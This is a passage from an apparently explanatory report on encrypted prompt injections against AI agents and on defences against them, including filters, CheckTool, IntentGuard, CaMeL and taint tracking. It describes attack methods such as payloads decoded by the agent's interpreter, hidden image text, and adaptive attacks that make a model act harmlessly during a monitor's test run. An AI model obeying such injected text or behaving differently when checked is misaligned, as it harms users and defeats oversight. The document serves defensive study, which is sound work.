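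A single successful demonstration establishes that an attack is possible but is little evidence of how often it would work. If every attempt had a 5 percent chance of working, a researcher who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one success. A low success rate would be only partly reassuring, because a criminal could also make 20 or even 2,000 attempts.

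The attempts within a study aren't independent either. In the blog-post test, each model faced 1,068 versions, which came from 89 wordings in 12 forms each. A model that had learned to recognize one wording might well have resisted most of its forms, so the test provides less information than 1,068 independent attempts would.

Products also change without notice. Adversa's success against Gemini fell over the summer of 2026, and Adversa can't say whether Google had updated its filters, its model or both. An attack's success rate against a product is only valid around the date of the test, whereas a researcher can rerun a test on an open model years later.

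For a fair comparison, a researcher would give the same agents the same instruction in readable and encoded form, with and without an interpreter and with and without a filter, and repeat each combination many times. None of the tests above does this. The blog-post test comes closest to comparing the readable and encoded forms, but it leaves out the interpreter and the filter, which are supposed to make encoding worthwhile.

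### Criminal use

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, and neither Adversa nor Salt Labs reports that a criminal has used its technique. TechRadar predicts that criminals will find a way around Manus's protections. SecurityWeek thinks encrypted injections should be taken seriously but names no victims. Another SecurityWeek headline reports Google's assessment that malicious prompt injections in general are increasing but are still unsophisticated. If so, encrypted payloads that a model decodes with its own interpreter are probably not yet common.

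The lack of reported cases is fairly weak evidence, though. In the attack on Grok, the user saw what looked like an ordinary summary request and got no warning, so a victim would have had little to report. Adversa also points out that an agent's operator can't work out afterwards what the agent read before it acted without records of every tool call and its full arguments. xAI is best placed to search for earlier uses of the attack against Grok, but it had not replied to Adversa's August messages by the time the report came out.

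## Can a filter catch the instructions?

An application could inspect an encrypted instruction in the page that arrives, in the program the model writes to decrypt it, and in the text the interpreter returns. What a filter can catch depends heavily on which of these it checks.

### The page, the code and the output

Suppose the museum's page again contains the marmalade instruction, encrypted with AES, along with the key and a request to decrypt it.

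| What the filter inspects | What it receives | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The incoming page | Ciphertext, a key and a readable decoding request | Any payload the filter doesn't decrypt |
| The code about to run | A short program that decrypts a string and prints the result | The payload, unless the filter runs the program |
| The interpreter's output | The marmalade instruction in plain English | Harm the program has already done, and instructions that look ordinary |

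A page filter can detect the injection only by its decoding request. It could reject every page that combines ciphertext with a request to decrypt it, but this would also block many programming tutorials.

A code filter can take the task into account. For example, if the user asked about opening hours, decrypting a string from a stranger's website is odd even if the program looks ordinary. The filter could also run the program in a sealed copy of the sandbox and read what it prints. This would reveal the payload before the real run does any damage, but every program would run twice, and an attacker can write one that prints nothing harmful in the trial.

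At the output, encryption no longer helps the attacker. In the basic agent loop, the application adds a tool's output o to the context unchecked. A filter P changes that step to:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ + (n, P(o))

The filter now receives the marmalade instruction in the same words the model would have read.

This check comes too late if the program does the harm itself, as Salt Labs' program could have done on Manus. A program can also save the decoded text in a file that the model opens later, so the filter has to cover every tool that returns text. If the returned text is still encoded, the output filter has the same problem as the page filter.

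Developers can't always install an output filter, either. When the code runs on Anthropic's servers, for example, only Anthropic could put a filter between the interpreter and the model.

### A gate on every tool result

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a "tool-result boundary gate" that intercepts whatever a tool returns, runs several detectors on it and assigns any suspicious text to a family of attacks. Depending on the family or the tool, the gate then blocks the text, passes it on with a warning, or quotes it so that it looks less like an instruction.

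Munirathinam says he named the design but did not invent it. He counts four research systems that used it between April and July 2026, including ClawGuard by Zhao and colleagues. He quotes results for another of the four, Token-Flow Firewall, whose developers report that it cut attack success to 12.5 percent and let 97.4 percent of harmless material through.

He gives no such figures for his own gate, part of his open-source tool prompt-shield, but he did test the tool's detectors. Its pattern-matching rules, which look for known phrasings, caught 63 percent of 8,276 attacks from three outside benchmarks. They caught about 92 percent of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions and about 99 percent of attempts to extract data, but only about 37 percent of subtler injections that read like an ordinary request, as the marmalade sentence does.

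Munirathinam then wrote a program to generate 50 business documents and put reworded injections in 30 of them. A fuller set of detectors, without the tool's trained classifier, caught 22 of the 30 and wrongly flagged two of the 20 clean ones. It caught every attempt to extract data but only one of six requests to reveal the system message. One detector, which looks for a sudden change in writing style, caught none of the injections in the new documents, though it had scored perfectly on a test set that Munirathinam designed with knowledge of how the detector works.

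In his tests, the pattern-matching rules wrongly flagged 0.9 percent of the harmless texts in NotInject, a collection that deliberately includes words typical of attacks, and 11 percent of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo. Even moderate false-alarm rates are a problem for an agent that reads many tool results. If a filter had an independent 10 percent chance of flagging each harmless result, it would raise at least one false alarm in 65 percent of tasks with ten such results.

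An independent developer ran these small tests on his own product, and he is unusually frank about the tests' weaknesses. He lists encoding among the methods an attacker might use but reports no separate test of encoded payloads.

### Tool-result parsing and CheckTool

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a defense that tries to pass on only the data the agent needs, whereas a gate tries to recognize bad text. Before the agent calls a tool, the ParseData module prompts a language model to specify the expected data, its format and its limits. After the call, the model extracts just that data from the result. For the museum, the expected data might be an opening and a closing time, so the model would keep "10 to 4" and drop the marmalade sentence.

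This doesn't work when the agent needs a whole email or article, because an injection in the text is then part of the expected data. Yu and colleagues added a second module, CheckTool, for these cases. It shows the tool's result to the model and checks whether the model calls another tool in response. If so, CheckTool either rejects the text or prompts the model to remove the part that triggered the call; otherwise, the text goes through.

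They tested both modules on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with three models and three standard attacks. The table shows the results for the strongest attack and the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack. The trained detector is a small classifier from the company Protect AI, and the tool filter limits the agent to the tools that a model selects as necessary for the task.

| Model | Measure | No defence | Trained detector | Tool filter | ParseData, then CheckTool |
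|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Attack success | 26% | 4% | 6% | 0.5% |
| | Tasks completed without attack | 62% | 39% | 65% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attack success | 22% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| | Tasks completed without attack | 49% | 34% | 44% | 29% |
| Qwen3 32B | Attack success | 30% | 6% | 8% | 0.1% |
| | Tasks completed without attack | 84% | 37% | 72% | 45% |

The two modules together stopped nearly every attack, but they also made Qwen3 fail almost half the tasks it could otherwise complete. CheckTool seems to be the main cause, since Qwen3 completed 42 percent of tasks with CheckTool alone and 64 percent with ParseData alone. Yu and colleagues found that models that reason more tend to mistake ordinary data for a trigger and delete something the task needs. They don't report a separate false-alarm rate, so the drop in completed tasks is the best available measure of these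 mistakes.

All three attacks were in plain text, so the test doesn't show how the modules handle encoded payloads. CheckTool's design suggests it might catch the encrypted museum page without decrypting anything, because the page's decoding request triggers a tool call if it persuades the model to call the interpreter. But it would probably also flag the page when the user wanted the text decoded.

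The interpreter's output is harder for ParseData. A model that has just written a decryption program expects some text back, and almost any sentence fits that description. CheckTool would still have a good chance of stopping decrypted instructions like those in the attack on Grok, which made the assistant open a web address. The marmalade instruction would get past CheckTool, since adding a word to an answer doesn't require a tool.

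Yu and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a doctor, and a tool result gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The agent calls the payment tool, as the user wanted, and pays the wrong person. ParseData accepts the false address because it has the right format, and CheckTool flags nothing because there is no unexpected tool call. The malicious helper that replaced Netflix's ticker with Nike's would get through for the same reasons.

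### Attacks designed for the defence

Yu and colleagues tested their defence with attacks that other people had written before it existed. A real attacker can study a defence first, or at least keep trying until something works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

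Their automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes a text, tries it against the defended model and uses the resulting score to propose a better one. In one version, a language model rewrites the most successful candidates from each round. In another, reinforcement learning trains the attacking model. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

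Four of the 12 defences were filters. The search attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71 percent of the time against PIGuard. Protect AI's detector had held attack success to between 4 and 6 percent in Yu and colleagues' test. It protected different models in the two tests, but the difference in attacks probably explains most of the gap.

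The successful texts often looked harmless. One presented the deletion of a file as a company rule about rescheduling meetings. A filter that rejected this sentence would also have to reject many real office messages, because nothing in the sentence shows that the rule is invented. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of filters. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, but not a complete defence.

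The other approaches did no better. Attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against spotlighting and 96 percent of the time against a model trained to resist injections.

The result for a defence called MELON is the most relevant to CheckTool because the two are so similar. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarize the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the tool results rather than the user's request. The search attack succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked. When the attacker did know, the search found instructions that told the model to act harmlessly during the summary, and the rate rose to 95 percent. CheckTool also relies on the model reacting to an injection during a test as it would during the task, so it may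 well have the same weakness, but Yu and colleagues didn't try an adaptive attack.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers considerable advantages. The search against the filters could use each filter's confidence score, which a commercial product might not reveal, and the researchers deliberately ignored how much an attack costs. Their success rates therefore describe what a determined attacker can eventually find, and an ordinary criminal's first attempt would do much worse. The human competitors, however, had only limited feedback. Together they succeeded on every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded on 69 percent.

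Munirathinam ran a much smaller version of this experiment. One detector caught 19 out of 20 attacks, but none after he switched to synonyms missing from its word list. The style detector caught all 20, but none after he shortened them, because it ignores texts under 100 tokens. The full set of detectors, including the trained classifier, still caught all 20 of the shortened attacks. But he had designed those attacks to beat only the style detector, so the test doesn't show how the full set would do against an attacker who had studied all of it.

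The main results of *The Attacker Moves Second* include no separate figures for encoded payloads, and the example attacks are in readable English. The results are still relevant to encrypted injections, because an attacker can find a payload that passes the output filter and then encrypt it. When the interpreter decrypts the payload, the filter receives text the attacker has already tested. An output filter therefore prevents an attacker from using encryption to hide a blatant instruction, but it is no better at detecting a subtle one than a filter on an unencrypted page.

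### Asking the model what it intends to do

An application could also check which instructions the model intends to follow, instead of looking for text that resembles an attack. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called IntentGuard that does this. It has a reasoning model list those instructions before answering. A separate program then compares each one with the passages in the context. If an instruction closely matches text from an untrusted source, IntentGuard either asks the user for confirmation or removes the passage and runs the model again.

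On a benchmark of web tasks, IntentGuard cut the success rate of an adaptive attack from 100 to 8.5 percent for Qwen3 32B and from 72.6 to 10.9 percent for gpt-oss-20B. Kang and colleagues report no false alarms, and IntentGuard reduced task performance in only one of their settings.

IntentGuard should in principle handle an instruction that an interpreter decrypts, provided the application marks the interpreter's output as untrusted. The instruction in the model's list of intentions would then match that output almost word for word. If the model decoded Base64 unaided, the comparison could fail because the plain English in its list would not match the encoded text on the page. The defence also relies on the model listing its intentions accurately, which an attacker would try to prevent.

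### Training against an attacker that learns

Later work has tried to make the model itself resist adaptive attacks. In the earlier formula s = f × r × b, this lowers b, the chance that the model obeys an instruction. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains an attacker and a defender together.

The attacker and defender both start as copies of the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker first learns from examples of successful injections. Then the two play against each other in simulated office, shopping and travel tasks. The attacker can place several injections in one task and revise each based on how the defender responded to the previous one. The defender earns 1 point for completing the task safely, loses 0.2 points for failing it safely and loses 1 point if the attack succeeds, whether or not it completes the task. Each side sometimes faces older versions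 of its opponent, so the defender doesn't forget how to resist earlier attacks. Finally, two larger models complete tasks while the trained attackers try to mislead them, and the defender learns to imitate their successful runs.

In 1,187 test cases with an adaptive attacker, the attacker's success rate fell from 41.3 percent for the original model to 0.2 percent for the final one. The share of tasks the model completed safely rose from 39.6 to 76.2 percent. Unlike Yu and colleagues' modules, the training didn't reduce performance when there was no attack.

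These results are impressive, but they don't show that CoER would withstand the kind of testing that broke the earlier defences. The 0.2 percent comes from one attacker model, which CoER's developers had trained. When Zhang and colleagues gave four of their attackers two attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded in 5 percent of cases. More encouragingly, when they froze the defender and trained an attacker further against it, the attacker's success rate never rose above 0.6 percent.

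The test attacker also wasn't very dangerous to larger models. Its attacks succeeded 0.4 percent of the time against GLM-5.2, which had no CoER training and was one of the two models that CoER's defender learned to imitate, and 0.8 percent of the time against GPT-5.4. CoER seems to have made a small model as resistant to this attacker as much larger ones, which is useful but doesn't establish a new level of security.

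CoER's final stage of training reduced attack success from 25.8 to 0.2 percent on the researchers' own test, but only from 15.8 to 14.1 percent on AgentLAB, an outside benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote the adaptive attacks. The tasks differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that part of what the defender learned is specific to the attackers it trained against. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker built on a different model might find weaknesses theirs missed. Their main results don't include a separate figure for encoded payloads.

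### What the impossibility proofs cover

Filters have some mathematical limits that engineering cannot remove. For example, no code filter can always tell, without running a program, whether it would ever print the marmalade instruction. If one could, it could also be used to determine whether any program that prints nothing ever finishes. Adding a final line that prints the instruction would create a program that prints it only if the original finishes, so checking the new program with the filter would settle the question. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program.

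*LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* (2023) is an earlier paper on filtering by meaning. Filtering code is better described as a computer security problem than as a machine learning challenge, since no amount of training data would produce a perfect filter.

Turing's limit matters less in practice because it assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory and that the filter never makes a mistake. A sandbox normally stops a program after a fixed time, so a filter could run the program for the same time and see what it prints. The limit also doesn't apply to an output filter, which receives the text after the program has printed it.

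The limit that Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove for page filters is closer to the encrypted injections described here. It uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that its author can finish quickly but that takes everyone else a long time. In the version they use, the author multiplies two large prime numbers to get n, picks a starting number r, and derives a key from:

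k = r^(2^T) mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who doesn't know the two primes has to start with r and square and take the remainder T times, using the previous result each time. With n = 35, r = 2 and T = 5, the results are 4, 16, 11, 16 and 11. Someone who knows that 35 is 5 × 7 can instead multiply 4 by 6 (each prime minus one) to get 24, divide 2⁵ by 24 to get a remainder of 8, and calculate 2⁸ mod 35, which is also 11. This shortcut is still quick when T is very large, so the author can make the long way as slow as they like by increasing T without slowing the shortcut much.

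In the proof, the attacker encrypts an instruction with such a key. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like a string of random bits. The attacker then runs a program that generates harmless prompts, using the string to make the program's random choices, so the result reads like any other harmless prompt. The target model recovers the string from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter with much less computing time than the model can't solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the attacker's prompt from a harmless one.

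The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
- The filter is much faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings.
- There are many possible harmless prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- The target is a model that someone has specially built to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds.

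Ball and colleagues accept that such a model is contrived, but reply that weaknesses which once seemed artificial have later caused real losses. Their example is a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which thieves took more than $60 million. They also prove stronger versions of their result for models that share a secret key with the attacker or publish a key the attacker can use. Those versions cover filters with as much computing time as the model.

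A code interpreter makes the first part of this scenario more realistic, because it lets an ordinary model do long calculations that a quick filter won't. But an ordinary model doesn't look for hidden puzzles unprompted. The museum's page would have to include instructions to look for one, and a filter can read those instructions. The proof therefore doesn't show that the encrypted attacks on today's assistants are undetectable.

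The proof also doesn't cover a filter that reads the interpreter's output. The puzzle hides the instruction only until the interpreter solves it and prints the result. An output filter can then read the plain text without solving the puzzle itself.

Ball and colleagues separately prove a result about output filters, but it concerns the model's own answers. In that proof, whether an answer is harmful depends on a puzzle hidden inside it, and solving the puzzle takes far longer than any practical filter can run. A decrypted request to add "marmalade" to an answer contains no such puzzle.

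An output filter may still misjudge that request, however much computing power it has, because the same words would be legitimate if the user had asked for the museum's house style.

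## How can a system track where an interpreter's output came from?

An application can record where an instruction came from, even though the wording doesn't show whether it is an attack. The application gives each piece of data a provenance label, stores the label outside the model, and copies any "untrusted" label to everything computed from that data. This is taint tracking, a form of information-flow control, which restricts where data can go according to its labels. Training can teach a model to prioritize some sources over others, but that defense still depends on the model's behavior. With labels, ordinary software can refuse an action even if an attacker has gotten the model to request it.

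### The propagation rule

An interpreter's output is untrusted if the code, any input or the context that led the model to write the code was untrusted. Write L(x) for the label of x, with 0 for trusted and 1 for untrusted. Then for an output o:

L(o) = max(L(code), L(inputs), L(context))

The context term matters because a model writes the code. Suppose the museum's page describes, in English, a program that builds a sentence from a list of letters. The model writes the program from scratch, and the program reads no files. The code and its inputs would contain no text from the page, even though the page's author determined the output.

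*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) formalizes this rule in a small programming language for agents. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. The conversation's label is at least as restrictive as that of any message sent to the model, and code the model writes runs with the conversation's label. A computer-checked proof shows that untrusted data can't affect a result labelled as trusted, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof assumes nothing about what code the model writes, so it holds even if an attacker completely controls the model's replies.

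### Labelling the museum's page

The rule is easiest to understand by comparing it with a simpler scheme, in which the application labels each output by the name of the tool that produced it. Suppose the application's developer has marked web fetches as untrusted and the company's own interpreter as trusted. The museum's page again contains an encrypted instruction, a key and a decoding request.

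| Step | Label by tool name | Label by the propagation rule |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks about Sunday | Trusted | Trusted |
| The fetch tool returns the page | Untrusted | Untrusted, from the museum's page |
| The model writes a decryption program | None, since no tool produced it | Untrusted, because the page is in the context |
| The interpreter returns the marmalade instruction | Trusted | Untrusted, from the museum's page |

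In the middle column, the attacker's words enter as untrusted ciphertext and leave as trusted English. The developer had a sensible reason to trust the interpreter, and it did run the program correctly, but its output is still untrusted data because the input came from an attacker.

The developer could instead mark all interpreter output as untrusted. This would cover the marmalade instruction, but it would also mark the average of three numbers the user had typed as untrusted, and it wouldn't record which page the instruction came from. Under the propagation rule, that average is trusted if the conversation contains nothing from outside.

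A label has no effect unless a policy uses it. For example, an application might refuse to send an email whenever the context is labeled untrusted. Few applications would refuse to show the user an answer for that reason, because they could then never report what a web page says. So a policy that covered web requests would stop the attack on Grok, but the stray "marmalade" would probably still appear.

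### Tracing influence through a model

The context term is also imprecise. Once the page has entered the conversation, every later program counts as untrusted, even one that adds up the user's own expenses. A more precise rule would require the application to know which parts of the context affected each program. This is hard to track because the model can paraphrase a sentence or act on it without repeating any of it.

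One approach is to ask the model. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that has the model report the sources of each argument in a tool call and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. This adds little overhead, but the report comes from the component under attack, and an injected instruction could presumably make the model name the user as the source.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which searches the record of a finished run for signs that untrusted text influenced the agent. This makes it useful for investigating an incident, but too late to block one. In 40 test scenarios, untrusted text affected what the agent did without being passed along as data. NeuroTaint identified 37 of these, while FIDES, a label-tracking system from Microsoft, identified 17. In 140 others, untrusted text was present but had no effect, and NeuroTaint wrongly flagged one while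 FIDES wrongly flagged 94. However, NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios designed to test several sources on overlapping topics, while FIDES flagged nine.

### Keeping the planner away from the page

An application can keep untrusted text away from the model that calls its tools. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed doing this with two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them and gives the privileged model only the names of the variables that hold the quarantined model's output.

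In the museum example, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the page and store it as VAR1, run the quarantined model on VAR1 to find Sunday's hours, store the answer as VAR2, and display VAR2. The decoding request reaches only the quarantined model, which has no interpreter, so nothing decrypts the instruction. If the page contained the marmalade sentence in plain English, the quarantined model might well add the word to VAR2, where the user would see it, but it couldn't send the user's email anywhere.

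Willison allowed one exception to the separation. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that its output is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. He called the overall design "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake can leak untrusted text to the privileged model.

It also has a flaw that he hadn't seen. In Willison (2025), *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, he credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding it. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and some meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the right steps without reading the notes. But an instruction in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's, and the assistant then follows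 the unchanged plan and sends the document to the attacker.

### CaMeL

DeepMind's system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds labels, called capabilities, that record where a value came from and who may read it. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records which variables it derived from which others. In the example, the address inherits the label of the notes it came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the email policy allows only trusted recipients, the assistant stops or asks the user.

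Under the propagation rule, CaMeL's code and context are both trusted, because the privileged model has read only the user's request when it writes the program. Only the inputs can be untrusted, and the interpreter can track those variable by variable. A user can still ask for the text on a page to be decoded. The program then includes a decoding step, and the decoded text inherits the page's label.

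In 2025, CaMeL solved 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. Garby and colleagues found a much larger drop on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share it completed. Banking may be especially hard because people often take payment details from a bill that someone else sent them.

Garby and colleagues also found two ways in which CaMeL's tracking can leak a secret. In the first, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false unless the customer's balance is above some threshold. CaMeL labels the variable only when that change happens, so if the balance is high, "rich" stays true and public, and anyone who can read it learns that the balance is high. In the second, a policy check that depends on a secret blocks a program, and ordinary Python code outside the tracked interpreter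 tries again. Each attempt can reveal one bit, so repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. Both leaks occur because the labels don't cover every path the information can take, and neither requires the model to misjudge anything.

### CaMeL's successors

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, on their formally verified language. Randori completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL running without policy checks, even though Randori's tracking was always on, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. These results are encouraging but cover only one of AgentDojo's sets of tasks.

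*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the program runs. The system maps every order in which the steps of CaMeL's plan could happen, then tests the map against rules such as "never send money to a recipient taken from untrusted data". If a sequence breaks a rule, the system describes the problem to the privileged model, which can write a new plan. Fixed text in the plan ranks as the most trusted data, followed by the user's values, tool output and the quarantined model's output. A value derived from several sources takes the rank of the least trusted one. Because the map must allow a loop to repeat any number of times, the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

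Other successors deal with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such an agent can't know in advance what will appear, so its plan needs branches, such as closing a cookie notice if there is one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents and identifies a remaining weakness called branch steering. An attacker makes an advertisement look like a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it because its plan includes closing such notices. The attack works without any instruction on the page and without the agent leaving its approved plan.

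Zingrillo, Foerster and Shumailov (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, tested branch steering on 101 tasks. The attacks succeeded 94.4 percent of the time against ordinary agents and 89.5 percent against a basic dual-model design, so separating the planner from the page barely helped. Their proposed system, COBRA, also limits the values and destinations that each branch can use. As with Bob's address, the problem is that a trusted plan acts on a stranger's data.

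### Decode-time provenance binding

CaMeL replaces the ordinary agent loop, whereas Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, add labels to agents that use MCP without changing the model or how the agents work together. They consider an email whose signature contains a company logo with a hidden instruction. A text filter can't read the instruction in the image. When an agent that summarizes the inbox passes the logo to a tool that extracts hidden or embedded text, the instruction becomes text, and another agent may then act on it.

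Their defence, decode-time provenance binding, assigns a label when a tool decodes something. Write R for a registered list of decoding tools, n for the tool that ran, and i for any of its inputs. The output o is untrusted in either of two cases:

L(o) = 1 if n ∈ R, or if L(i) = 1 for some input i

Otherwise it is trusted. The software layer that handles all MCP calls then creates a record:

(o, n, L, π, δ, σ)

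Here π describes the origin, δ lists the inputs the output depends on, and σ is an HMAC signature, a short code computed from the rest of the record and a secret key that never leaves the layer. An agent that changes "untrusted" to "trusted" can't compute a matching code, so anyone who checks the signature will notice the change.

The layer keeps these records in a ledger that agents can't edit, along with a list of the untrusted decoded items that have entered each agent's context. Agents receive only a reference to each record. When an agent wants to use a critical tool, such as one that sends email or exports passwords, the layer makes the following checks:

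1. It looks up the records for the tool's arguments, and for everything those arguments depend on.
2. It recomputes each signature and blocks the call if one doesn't match.
3. It blocks the call if a record is missing or any of them is untrusted.
4. It blocks the call if the agent's context has received an untrusted decoded item that nobody has cleared.

The last check covers influence that leaves no trace in the call's arguments. A compromised agent could request a password export and attach a properly signed, trusted record from an unrelated settings file. The signatures would all match, but the layer would still block the call because its ledger shows that the hidden instruction had entered the context. In the researchers' tests, this attack worked when they switched off the ledger, and a forged label worked when they switched off the signatures and a remote system relied only on the record.

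### What the image test measured

Yocam and colleagues hid instructions in the lowest-order bits of an image's pixels, in its frequency pattern or in its metadata. They combined each of these three methods with eight ways of writing the text, such as Base64 or lookalike letters, to make 24 payloads.

| Defence | Attacks that leaked secrets, out of 24 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 100% |
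| Keyword scanner | 15 | 62.5% |
| Pattern-matching parser | 15 | 62.5% |
| Basic taint tracking | 0 | 0% |
| Decode-time provenance binding | 0 | 0% |

The 100 percent is best read as the share of attacks that nothing blocked. These figures don't show how often a model would obey the hidden instruction. The test agents ran on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, but Yocam and colleagues explain that the security decision doesn't depend on the model, and they don't report how often it followed the payloads. In the earlier formula s = f × r × b, the test measures something like f, the chance of getting past the defence, and assumes the instruction is decoded and obeyed.

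The 0 percent result follows almost directly from the design. The layer never reads the payload, so rewording it has no effect, and every attack in this test used a registered decoder. Basic taint tracking did equally well in this test. The signatures and the ledger helped only in the separate tests with a dishonest agent.

The defence also blocked one of the three legitimate tasks that Yocam and colleagues tried. It was an authorized payment that used an invoice number read from an image, which made the number untrusted. They then added an audited exception, in which a person or a policy approves one specific value and the layer logs the approval. With the exception, all three tasks succeeded, and an attack from the same decoder still failed. The rise from 67 to 100 percent therefore comes from a single payment. A careless reviewer could also approve a false invoice number.

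The researchers acknowledge that the mechanism protects actions and not the text of a summary. A decoded marmalade instruction could still change the answer.

### Why a list of decoders is not enough

The mechanism depends on the list R being complete. When Yocam and colleagues left a decoder off the list, its output counted as trusted and the attack succeeded. They also tried adding a harmless tool that decodes nothing, and the layer blocked a legitimate call. They recommend a short, audited list.

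That works for a tool that only extracts text from images, but a code interpreter can run any decoding scheme, including one an attacker has just invented. It can calculate an average in one call and decrypt AES in the next. If the developer leaves the interpreter off the list, the encrypted museum page can get through. But if the interpreter is on the list, even a simple average is untrusted, and calculating one blocks critical tools until someone clears the result.

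The propagation rule avoids this choice because it follows the data instead of the type of tool. If the application labels the museum's page as untrusted when it arrives, the decrypted instruction inherits that label from the code, the inputs and the context. Taken literally, Yocam and colleagues' formula labels a fetched page as trusted, since fetching isn't decoding, so a developer would also have to label outside sources. The list would then be a useful second check for material whose origin the application had failed to record.

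### A study of policies and taint tracking

A label-based defence needs a policy that decides which actions to allow. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, November 2026) tested several such policies with real models. The study ran Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B on 13 simulated tasks, with injections placed in what the tools returned. An ordinary program checked each proposed tool call before it ran.

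The strictest policy allowed only the calls and arguments that the user's task required, and limited where confidential data could go. Under this policy, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64 percent of 156 attempts and the larger one in 84 percent. The program usually stopped the attacks, which succeeded in 1.3 percent of attempts with the smaller model and 7.7 percent with the larger one.

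All 14 successful attacks came from one task, in which the agent had to write a report on pressure readings and the injection told it to falsify the report. The policy allowed the agent to write that file and could not check whether the contents were true. The marmalade instruction would get past the policy for the same reason.

These rates are low partly because Aljumaily and colleagues gave the policy the same list of authorized actions that they used to judge whether an attack had succeeded. A real developer would have to work out the list and would make mistakes. The results also depended on how thorough the checking code was. Of 33 attack variants, a simple list of permitted tools would have let through 27, basic checks on the arguments 18, more careful checks six and the strictest policy one.

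For the larger model, spotlighting combined with a detector did better than the strictest policy and stopped all 156 attacks. But those attacks were fixed in advance, and Nasr and colleagues have shown that such defences can do very badly against an attacker who adapts.

The study's results on taint tracking come only from a simulation. In it, the model always obeys the attacker, and the reviewer at first catches 90 percent of bad requests but gets worse when tired. With the strictest policy alone, average harm was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 10. It fell to 0.26 when the system also asked the reviewer to approve riskier actions after untrusted text had entered the session, which led to an average of 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. When taint tracking failed completely, harm returned to 0.69 but went no higher, because the strictest policy didn't depend on taint labels.

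Without any policy, the reviewer and the labels never stopped this attacker. The model kept sending requests until the reviewer made a mistake, and it carried out a severe action every time. Automatically refusing all requests after the first reduced its success rate to 17 percent.

The simulation used one label for a whole session, with an assumed 95 percent chance that the label would survive. It therefore provides little evidence of how well a real system could track a label through a program written by a model.

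### How labels spread

Even when labels work as intended, they only become more restrictive, so an agent that reads enough outside material may end up unable to do anything useful. Researchers call this problem label creep. After reading the museum's page, a strict assistant couldn't email the opening hours to the user's sister or send an unrelated message the user dictated five minutes later.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system designed to delay making the context's label more restrictive. When a tool returns a result that would restrict the label further, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then query a quarantined model for a specific piece of information in a fixed format.

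With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under the same kind of strict enforcement, it completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when both used the reasoning model o1. With the policy checks off, its extra steps reduced performance by 6.3 percent. These results are from 2025, and newer models may handle the variables better.

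Splitting the work among several agents can also slow the spread of labels. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 9,000 abstract tasks without running any language model. An agent that received labelled data kept the label for the rest of the task. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that a policy might block, meaning those that introduced a restrictive label or ran under one.

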